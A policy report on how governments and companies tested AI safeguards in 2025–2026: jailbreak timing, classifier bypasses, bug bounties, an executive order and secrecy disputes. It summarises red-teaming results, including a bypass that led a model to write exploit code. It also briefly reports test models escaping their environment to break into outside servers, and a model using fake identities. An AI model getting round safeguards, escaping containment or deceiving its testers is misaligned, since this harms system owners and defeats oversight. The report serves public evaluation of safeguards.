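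The access testers have can shift the figure in the opposite direction. UK AISI sometimes tests systems before release, or with safeguards that differ from the public ones. It does not say whether its experts had privileged help in the two timed tests, as they did in the 2025 work with OpenAI.

Hours of human work also become a less informative measure of how hard a safeguard is to break as automation improves. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

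The timing stops when the expert finds the jailbreak, so it measures protection only against people who must invent an attack themselves. Protection against people who copy one depends on how long the method stays secret and how quickly the developer blocks it.

The 40-fold comparison also measures only whether the model complied, and AISI cautions that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use. AISI uses a stricter standard for its broader claim that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Those jailbreaks reliably produced answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

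The institute said it aimed to publish the report regularly, but its AISI blog listed no second edition by 25 November 2026. The headline comparison is therefore still based on two systems from 2024 and 2025.

### Protection differs by subject, company and access

The differences between safeguards at the same point in time are almost as large as the improvement over six months. The table combines figures from the report and Davies's talk.

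| Comparison | Harder to break | Easier to break | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes | 42 |
| One model, biological misuse and other harmful requests | 5 hours | 10 minutes | 30 |
| Recent models from different companies | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 10 |

A good result in biology is therefore weak evidence of how the same model handles other kinds of harmful request. Developers often build a monitor for one subject, and it may do nothing in others. Some subjects are also easier to defend because they have few legitimate uses, so developers can block requests without inconveniencing many people. UK AISI found gaps even within a well-defended subject, where models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

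Companies also choose which of their systems receive the best defences. Some recent systems gave way to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

Models with openly available weights are harder still to protect. Users can run them without monitors and cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse requests. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. UK AISI's experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as they broke the less well defended closed ones.

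One possible remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI reported early signs in 2025 that this could work. In October 2026 it tested the approach on open-weight protein models and found that it was effective and selective, but that further training could undo it.

Open-weight models limit how much a safeguard on a closed model can achieve. In 2026 UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about four to seven months behind leading closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A dangerous ability that a company restricts with strong safeguards may therefore be available without them within a year.

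AISI accepts that safeguards can't prevent all misuse, but argues that they create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widespread. In hacking, for example, defenders could use the strongest models to find and repair weaknesses in their software. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a safeguard's value depends on what governments and companies do with that time.

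### Claude Fable 5 and the tests of 2026

Anthropic's system cards from 2026, which describe the tests on its new models, show how government safeguard tests fitted into its releases. In April the company withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities, not to a failed safeguard test.

In June Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with added safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The hacking safeguards use the two-stage design of Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers. If the system blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

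UK AISI attacked the launch version of the safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the institute needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. It took about two more days to extend the method to longer tasks, in which the model works as an agent. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but the testers could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

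Anthropic released the model on 9 June, while the testing was still under way. The card does not report a fix for UK AISI's jailbreak or a retest. Anthropic said it would keep working with the institute on the safeguards.

UK AISI warned against comparing these few days with the seven hours in the earlier report and concluding that safeguards had improved again. It had worked on a compressed schedule and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks, so it did not regard the time as a measure of Fable 5's relative strength. In addition, this test concerned hacking, while the earlier one concerned biology.

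Other testers attacked the same or similar safeguards. They included the private companies Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, and members of the public taking part in bug bounties.

| Tester | System | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; parts of longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
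| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

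The most informative comparison is between UK AISI and the unnamed partner, because both tried single requests on the launch version. Ready-made attacks failed completely, but an attack that specialists developed for the system worked within hours. US AISI found the same pattern in its hijacking tests in early 2025.

The bounty results are less reassuring than they look. Participants could not automate their attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, as a real attacker might. These restrictions may partly explain why there were only two successes in 1,000 hours. The bounties also required participants to complete whole tasks, whereas UK AISI counted answers to single questions.

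Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible, and expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI's interim results are consistent with this assessment for complete hacking operations but not for single answers. Which result matters more depends on the attacker, because a skilled hacker may need only an occasional answer, while an unskilled one needs the model to do most of the work.

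Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

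Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

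Part of the dispute was that nobody had an agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting one. It proposed to score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it.

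Attack time mostly reflects the last of these. The Amazon technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests were right, even if someone could find it quickly. But a developer could give these scores to flaws in its own product, and it would have an obvious interest in scoring them low.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. Anthropic had also changed what the safeguards were meant to block. Claude Opus 5, from July, had the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that it was allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, and Fable 5.1 was allowed to do so too. Some of what the Amazon researchers obtained by a bypass in June was therefore probably permitted by September, so attack times from before and after the change don't measure the same thing.

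### Whether companies kept their pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed voluntary arrangements another way, by checking whether the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024 did what they promised.

The research team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their wording. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three questions: whether the company tested its models internally, whether outsiders tested them, and whether the tests covered all the risks the text listed. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the requirement by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

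The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The lowest average was for protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives that average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the company scores it lists imply 17%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments, based on their 2024 memoranda with US AISI. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming covered every listed risk.

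A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues excluded journalism and other outside evidence. Google got no point for sharing information with governments, although Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to its models by early 2024. A high score is equally limited as evidence of safety, because a company can publish a policy, hire red-teamers and join an industry forum while its safeguards remain easy to break.

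The wording of the commitments caused some of the scorers' disagreements. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", with no indication of how much authority or money would be enough. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments with a stated test of completion, and public reports on what each company has done, for example six months after it signs. They add that these reports should clarify whether the pledge changed companies' conduct.

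### Did government testing make the difference?

The same uncertainty applies to government testing. Testing improves a safeguard only if the testers find a flaw that the developer would have missed or found later. The fix must also keep working in new versions of the model and against small variations on the original attack.

UK AISI links the rise from ten minutes to seven hours with new layers of defence, including better safety training and monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and with greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Government testers, company staff, contractors and bounty hunters all contributed to those efforts, and AISI does not claim that its own work caused the rise.

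The large gap between subjects doesn't separate these influences either. Companies built their strongest extra defences against biological misuse, and UK AISI also spent months in 2025 attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards. Company spending, government testing or both could explain why a model resists biological requests for five hours but other requests for only ten minutes.

Safeguards seem unlikely to have become harder to break mainly because more capable models are better at recognising harmful requests. UK AISI tested this explanation using data from a public contest it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents. Models' scores on a set of difficult science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The contest did not measure the time needed to break biological safeguards, so it doesn't rule the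 explanation out there. But a 40-fold change in six months would be surprising if general ability were the main cause.

Companies' own work is a more serious alternative explanation for stronger safeguards. In an August 2025 account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, Anthropic listed nine ways of assessing risk, and testing by UK AISI and CAISI was part of one of them. For Fable 5, it repeatedly trained the hacking classifiers on attacks from its own red-teaming systems. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. This work would probably have strengthened the safeguards without government involvement.

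Bug bounties may find many of the same flaws, but they were far from universal. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that half of the companies they studied had met their commitment on bounties and outside reports of flaws. Government testers could make a larger difference at a company like that, if it gave them access.

Careful companies may also be more likely to volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed agreements with US AISI by the end of 2024, also scored highest on the White House commitments. This suggests a link, but each company earned a point for its agreement. If the question about agreements were excluded, OpenAI would have 24 points out of 29, and Anthropic and Google would tie on 23. Google had no agreement with US AISI at the time, so some companies with a good record on the commitments had not signed one.

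The Fable 5 bypass shows how hard it can be to assign credit even when the events are public. Amazon's researchers, not government testers, found it while UK AISI was testing the same safeguards. The government used an export control to stop the model's distribution, worked with Anthropic on the new classifier and tested the result. The export control was very different from voluntary testing, and it may have done more than any test report to speed up the repair.

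CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, a comparison that the published accounts of the 2025 repairs mostly lacked. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no scores from their tests. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and applies to the technique in the Amazon report. It doesn't show how the classifier would perform against an attacker who knew about the change and tried a slightly different technique.

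CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent comes closest of the 2025 cases to meeting the first condition, though another tester might have found the same vulnerabilities a month later.

Comparing classifiers within one company would show the effect of government testing more clearly than comparing companies that accept government testers with companies that don't, because those two groups also differ in money, skill and caution. A developer building classifiers for several subjects could draw lots to decide which classifiers government testers attack for six weeks, while its own staff and bounty hunters attack all of them. After the repairs, a new team that doesn't know the result of the draw would spend the same number of hours trying to break each classifier.

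If the classifiers the government tested took longer to break than the untested ones, the testing would be the likely reason, because random selection would prevent the company from submitting only its best or worst work. With only a few classifiers, luck could still produce a difference, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment over several releases. Rerunning the old attacks and close variations of them six months later would show whether the repairs had lasted.

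It would take fewer resources to keep the government's findings sealed for a few weeks while the company continued its own search. This would be acceptable only for prototypes with no users, since it leaves known flaws unfixed. Suppose the government testers found 12 flaws, the company found 20, and eight were on both lists. The four flaws that only the government found would be its distinct contribution, at least over that period.

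The overlap would also give a rough idea of how many flaws remained. The company found eight of the government's 12, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 20 would be two-thirds of a total of 30. Together the two teams found 24, so about six would remain. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first. A developer could publish these counts without describing any of the attacks.

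## April to November 2026: wider testing in the United States and less public reporting

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. These brought the number of participating developers to five, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose 2024 agreements CAISI had renegotiated. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date. The announcement did not list them or give separate counts for evaluations of safeguards and capabilities.

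Some American developers of advanced models, including Meta and Nvidia, were not among the five companies. The government does not appear to have published any of the agreements, so outsiders still can't tell how long CAISI has access to a model or who decides what it may publish. NIST explained only that the renegotiated terms reflect the commerce secretary's instructions to the centre and the administration's AI Action Plan.

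The agreements let a wider range of people take part in tests, including evaluators from other agencies. These evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across government that CAISI convenes. A weapons scientist may notice a dangerous answer that an AI researcher would miss. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so these specialists can also judge what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

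The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which the National Nuclear Security Administration began doing with Claude in 2024. Testers there can use questions whose answers are secret, but the results may be secret too. A developer whose engineers lack security clearances might learn that a model had failed without learning which answers caused concern, which would make the safeguard harder to repair.

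### Executive Order 14409

A month later the White House added a separate scheme. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces it to Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release. An early draft of the president's order proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release. The Next Web reported that President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he thought the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

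The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up this process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
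3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence, decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, which get early access partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

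The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before a public launch, though press accounts often described them as a period before public release. The order sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could give the government two days and still act within the order. The maximum is only slightly longer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues proposed as a minimum for their most basic level of access.

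The scheme is narrower than CAISI's testing. Only hacking ability counts towards the designation, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would fall outside it. The benchmark measures only capability, and the section on frontier models doesn't mention safeguards against misuse. The order tries to limit misuse mainly by controlling who gets a model first. It includes no check of whether the model's refusals and classifiers would hold up after public release.

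The order also does not mention CAISI, industry's official point of contact for testing. It names the director of NIST only as the official through whom the other agencies consult the commerce secretary. The NSA director has the decisive role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. It proposes outside assessors who could catch errors.

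Such errors are likely enough to matter. If a faulty early version of a model scored too low, as o1 probably did in the 2024 tests, the model could wrongly fall below the threshold, and nobody outside the process could tell.

The NSA will build its benchmark whichever companies take part, and it can run the benchmark on any model already on sale. In that sense, companies could not opt out of the agency's oversight, as Breaking Defense (2026) wrote. But the order gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, therefore warned of gaps in coverage if big developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

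### How voluntary the scheme is

On paper the scheme is voluntary. Under one clause, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president probably could not have made it compulsory alone. Just Security argued that a compulsory permit would need a basis in statute, that the order cites none, and that the courts would have blocked a permit imposed without that basis.

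The government did have export controls, however, and on 12 June it used them against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, the Commerce Department's directive led to a worldwide suspension within 90 minutes, and nobody had previously used the legal authority behind it to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned at first only for organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners.

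Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI dropped its plan to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and began instead with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". It said that the government had requested the change and that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to reach a general launch as quickly as possible. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI its approval.

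Critics on both the left and the right said the voluntary system amounted to mandatory approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called the result a de facto licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in disguise in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. He blamed a lack of preparation and a failure to hire experts.

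In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House now decided which organisations could use the most capable new models (summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their hacking models themselves, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, but would now need explicit government approval for the lists. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

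Government records later gave some support to what CNBC's sources had said. In Protect Democracy's lawsuit, officials had to describe in October the documents they were withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that 28 of the 30 were messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest was sent five weeks before the framework was finished.

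The official's denial could still be literally true, because clearing early customers is different from approving a public release. According to the descriptions, the partners came from customer lists the companies had submitted, so the government was probably vetting the companies' choices more than making its own.

The Center for American Progress also claims that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but the evidence for this is weaker. The export controls followed the bypass of a safeguard and came before the framework existed, so they were not a response to a company refusing to join it. No public case shows a company suffering for declining to take part. The think tank itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

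A developer would still have good reason to comply without such a case. The government can take a product off the market in an afternoon, under unpublished criteria. The Department of Defense had also been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026 over whether to designate the company a "supply chain risk", so a developer might reasonably wonder whether technical findings would be the only consideration. The scheme is voluntary in law, and in practice too for companies with less capable models, but refusing is risky for a company whose next model is likely to be covered. A bill from Senator Warner would make the NSA's review compulsory, with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

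### What the government stopped publishing

In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the instruction to a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. The pause had no obvious end, because the order requires agencies to build the benchmark by 1 August and then "maintain" it, with no end date.

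Without public reports like those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, outsiders have to rely more on what developers choose to share, such as the praise from CAISI's researchers that Anthropic quoted when it brought back Fable 5.

On 3 August a White House official announced that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. The official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

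The next day, officials went through the framework with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nvidia staff also took part in the meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation did not know what the framework contained and that the White House had no plan to publish it. The order did not require the White House to do so.

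Foreign governments could not see the framework either. The order lets the US government examine a covered model before other trusted partners receive it, but doesn't say whether a foreign government can be one of those partners. When Axios asked about the scheme, Britain did not respond and the European Union declined to comment. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the effect on sharing models with other governments among the points the administration had left unclear. If the framework gives the US government exclusive access for up to 30 days, UK AISI could lose some of the time it now gets with models before release.

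Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, according to the Center for American Progress. On 9 September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release the framework. A day later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released it.

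Congress also had a practical reason to want the details, because it had to decide whether to extend legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September. Companies rely on these protections when they share reports of software vulnerabilities. In July the White House had launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse created under the same order to collect and prioritise such reports. At the launch, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the protections. Lawmakers had to decide on the extension without having seen the terms on which companies took part.

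### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy tried to get the documents through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 7 August it wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It had received no documents by 1 September, so it sued all four that day.

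The group asked for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms they had accepted, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. It argued that secret rules disable the usual checks on government, because Congress can't oversee a programme without seeing its terms, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and companies denied early access can't find out why.

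The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly makes its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and rejects the opposing party's committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard for outsiders to detect without published criteria or a list of partners.

In mid-September the government made its first response, handing over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described them as almost entirely redacted. They revealed little beyond the involvement of two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories in a joint filing with the government.

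On 30 October the government answered the narrower request. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. Its letter came with an index describing each one:

| Withheld record | Pages | Date (2026) | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity law; internal deliberation, presidential communications and legal advice |
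| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation, presidential communications and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November and noted that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

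The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's description of the framework in August as unclassified, because this exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. Both statements could be true, since Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, allows officials, under strict conditions, to classify a document after someone has requested it. But officials had by then gone over the framework with several companies. Either the companies' staff had security clearances, or they saw less than the full text, or the government decided to classify the document only after discussing it with them.

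The claim of protection for internal deliberation also looks weak for a finished policy. That protection lets officials argue frankly before they decide, and American courts have generally required agencies to disclose the rules they then apply. The claim fits the draft order better. The government offered that draft as its record on the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE because it includes discussion between White House staff and Justice Department lawyers. The index lists nothing described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE.

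The government did not cite confidential business information as a reason for withholding the framework's seven pages. It cited that reason only for the messages about trusted partners.

### When secrecy is justified

Officials and companies give several reasons for keeping test results secret. Some of these reasons apply for years, while others stop applying the day a model goes on sale.

Developers would not lend unreleased models to testers who might expose trade secrets such as a model's design, training methods and launch date. The order promises developers confidentiality and protection for intellectual property. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for developers, calls such protections critical for companies that don't want material about their models to spread, including through public records requests. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government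 store of sensitive model details would attract hackers.

There is no need to withhold a model's test scores after release to protect its design, which can stay valuable for years, or its launch date, which is already public by then. The American and British institutes published detailed scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 within four weeks of each launch, and neither company is known to have complained that this revealed a trade secret.

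Publishing exploit details, the exact steps that defeat a safeguard or break into software, helps attackers if the flaw has not been fixed, so temporary secrecy is easy to defend. Security researchers already limit how long they keep such details secret. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI developers can often fix flaws faster because their models run on their own computers. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the weakness that allowed CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, and it could have published a technical account soon afterwards without endangering users.

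Some jailbreak methods should stay secret for longer. A jailbreak for an open-weight model may work for as long as people keep copies of that model, and a method that defeats one company's classifiers may also defeat a competitor's. In these cases, testers can still disclose that they found a serious flaw, how long it took them to find it and whether the fix worked.

Classified information is the hardest kind for outsiders to judge, but the NSA has sound reasons to hide its benchmark. Publishing the questions would inflate the scores of models trained on them and might reveal which hacking methods the agency knows. Hiding the threshold also helps, because a developer that knew it could make a model score just below it.

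The usual term of classification is too long for AI, however. Under Executive Order 13526, information stays classified for ten years if officials can't settle on an earlier date, but AI models become outdated within months. The government could also publish much about the scheme without revealing any test questions. Once the models were on sale, it could state how many it had assessed, how many had crossed the threshold and how many days it had spent testing each.

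Two governments can also make different decisions about what to publish, as the British and American institutes did with their biology results in 2024. They used different tests, so both decisions may have been right. But the example shows that officials have a good deal of discretion, and when they refuse to publish, an outsider can't tell whether they used it well.

Some test results would only embarrass a company or the government. Embarrassment alone does not justify secrecy, but there is a practical argument for sparing companies some of it. When testing is voluntary, a developer that expects bad publicity may stop submitting its models, and the government then learns nothing about them.

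The argument is strongest before a release, when the developer can still fix the fault and no customer relies on the product yet. It is weaker after release, because customers need to know which products did badly. In the United States it has been weaker still since June 2026, because the government can now suspend a model worldwide and so has less reason to worry that an unflattering report will make the developer stop cooperating.

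Developers can also withstand embarrassing disclosures. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on why its safeguards had failed. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts these disclosures with the government's silence and argues that testers can't learn whether the official review would catch a similar failure.

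The comparison is limited because OpenAI chose to publish and was explaining an attack that had already happened, whereas attackers may still be able to exploit a flaw in an unreleased model. Still, the case shows that a company and outside experts can publicly document a serious failure within about six weeks.

One document often mixes several of these kinds of information. A report on a jailbreak might contain the attack itself, part of the developer's content policy and a score that makes the developer look careless. Withholding the whole report protects all three, although testers have grounds to withhold only the attack and the policy. They could instead remove those two parts, give a reason for each removal and set a date to review it. The index in Protect Democracy's lawsuit did the simplest part of this by attaching a reason to each record. From that short index, the public learned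 how long the framework was, when officials finished it and how often they wrote to companies about trusted partners. The White House had announced none of this.

### How UK AISI's practice compares

UK AISI has kept publishing through changes to its name and department, but it often leaves out details that readers would need to judge a particular company. For example, it has reported how long its experts took to break systems without naming those systems.

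The institute is more open about models whose weights anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not need their developers' permission to test them, and it had no early access to lose. The public has often learned of its findings on closed models from the developer's own documents, as with its jailbreak of Fable 5.

Until the pause in June 2026, the American body's joint reports with UK AISI gave it a precedent for telling customers how a particular product had performed. UK AISI more often described the field as a whole, which protects access but makes it difficult to hold any one company responsible for a weak safeguard.

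Britain has been more open than the United States about the arrangements themselves. It published its memoranda with four developers in full, although they leave out the terms that matter most to testers. Outsiders know the American agreements of 2024 and 2026 only from announcements.

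## Autumn 2026: independence from developers and from governments

In September 2026 news broke that the White House had interrupted UK AISI's early access to new American models. In October the administration planned to move senior staff from its own testing centre into the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, began letting private evaluators work inside their companies. None of these testers is fully independent, but they depend on different people for different things. Four questions help to sort this out:

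- Who grants access to the model, and can they take it back?
- Who pays for the work?
- Who can change, delay or stop a report?
- Who appoints the testers and directs them?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independent evaluators as people who hold no equity in the developer and don't depend on it financially or operationally. This definition mainly addresses financial independence. An evaluator could meet it and still lose access whenever the developer chose, and it doesn't cover interference by a government.

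Access is harder to get for AI models than for most products, because testers cannot buy an unreleased model and have to ask the developer for it. The Associated Press, in a November story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasted AI testing with car safety tests, in which government researchers crash vehicles and share the data with the public. Those researchers can buy cars that are already on sale.

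### Britain loses early access and regains it

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test the model before the launch (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic had also released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 without giving UK AISI a chance to test them, before the two had an established working relationship, although Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called the Mythos 5.1 launch the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release.

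Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. It did not explain why it had left out UK AISI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). IBTimes UK noted in the headline that the institute had caught the previous Mythos model using fake identities during a hacking test. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic was punishing a critical tester, though some readers may have suspected it. A simpler explanation emerged two weeks later.

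On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to ensure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

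The evidence on which models UK AISI missed is firmer for some than for others:

| Model | Launch (2026) | Early access for UK AISI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, approved partners only | No | UK AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| OpenAI's Astra | 3 September | Yes | Press reports that UK AISI tested it that week |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Probably not | Press reports based on the White House request |
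| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Probably not | Press reports based on the White House request |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. Astra is the odd case because OpenAI rated its hacking ability as "critical", which made it the kind of model the White House was worried about. American officials may already have finished checking it, or the request may have reached OpenAI later.

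If UK AISI missed the three later models, it could still test the public versions after their launch. But it would have lost the chance to report flaws before anyone could exploit them, and ordinary accounts don't include helpful-only models or classifier scores. Mythos 5.1 was a greater loss because the institute couldn't sign up for it as a customer.

The security argument for the request has some force. A model that excels at hacking may find weaknesses in American systems, and it could leak from any additional organisation that holds it. But this supports giving American defenders early access more than it supports making British testers wait. UK AISI's safeguard tests also protect Americans, who use the same models with the same classifiers.

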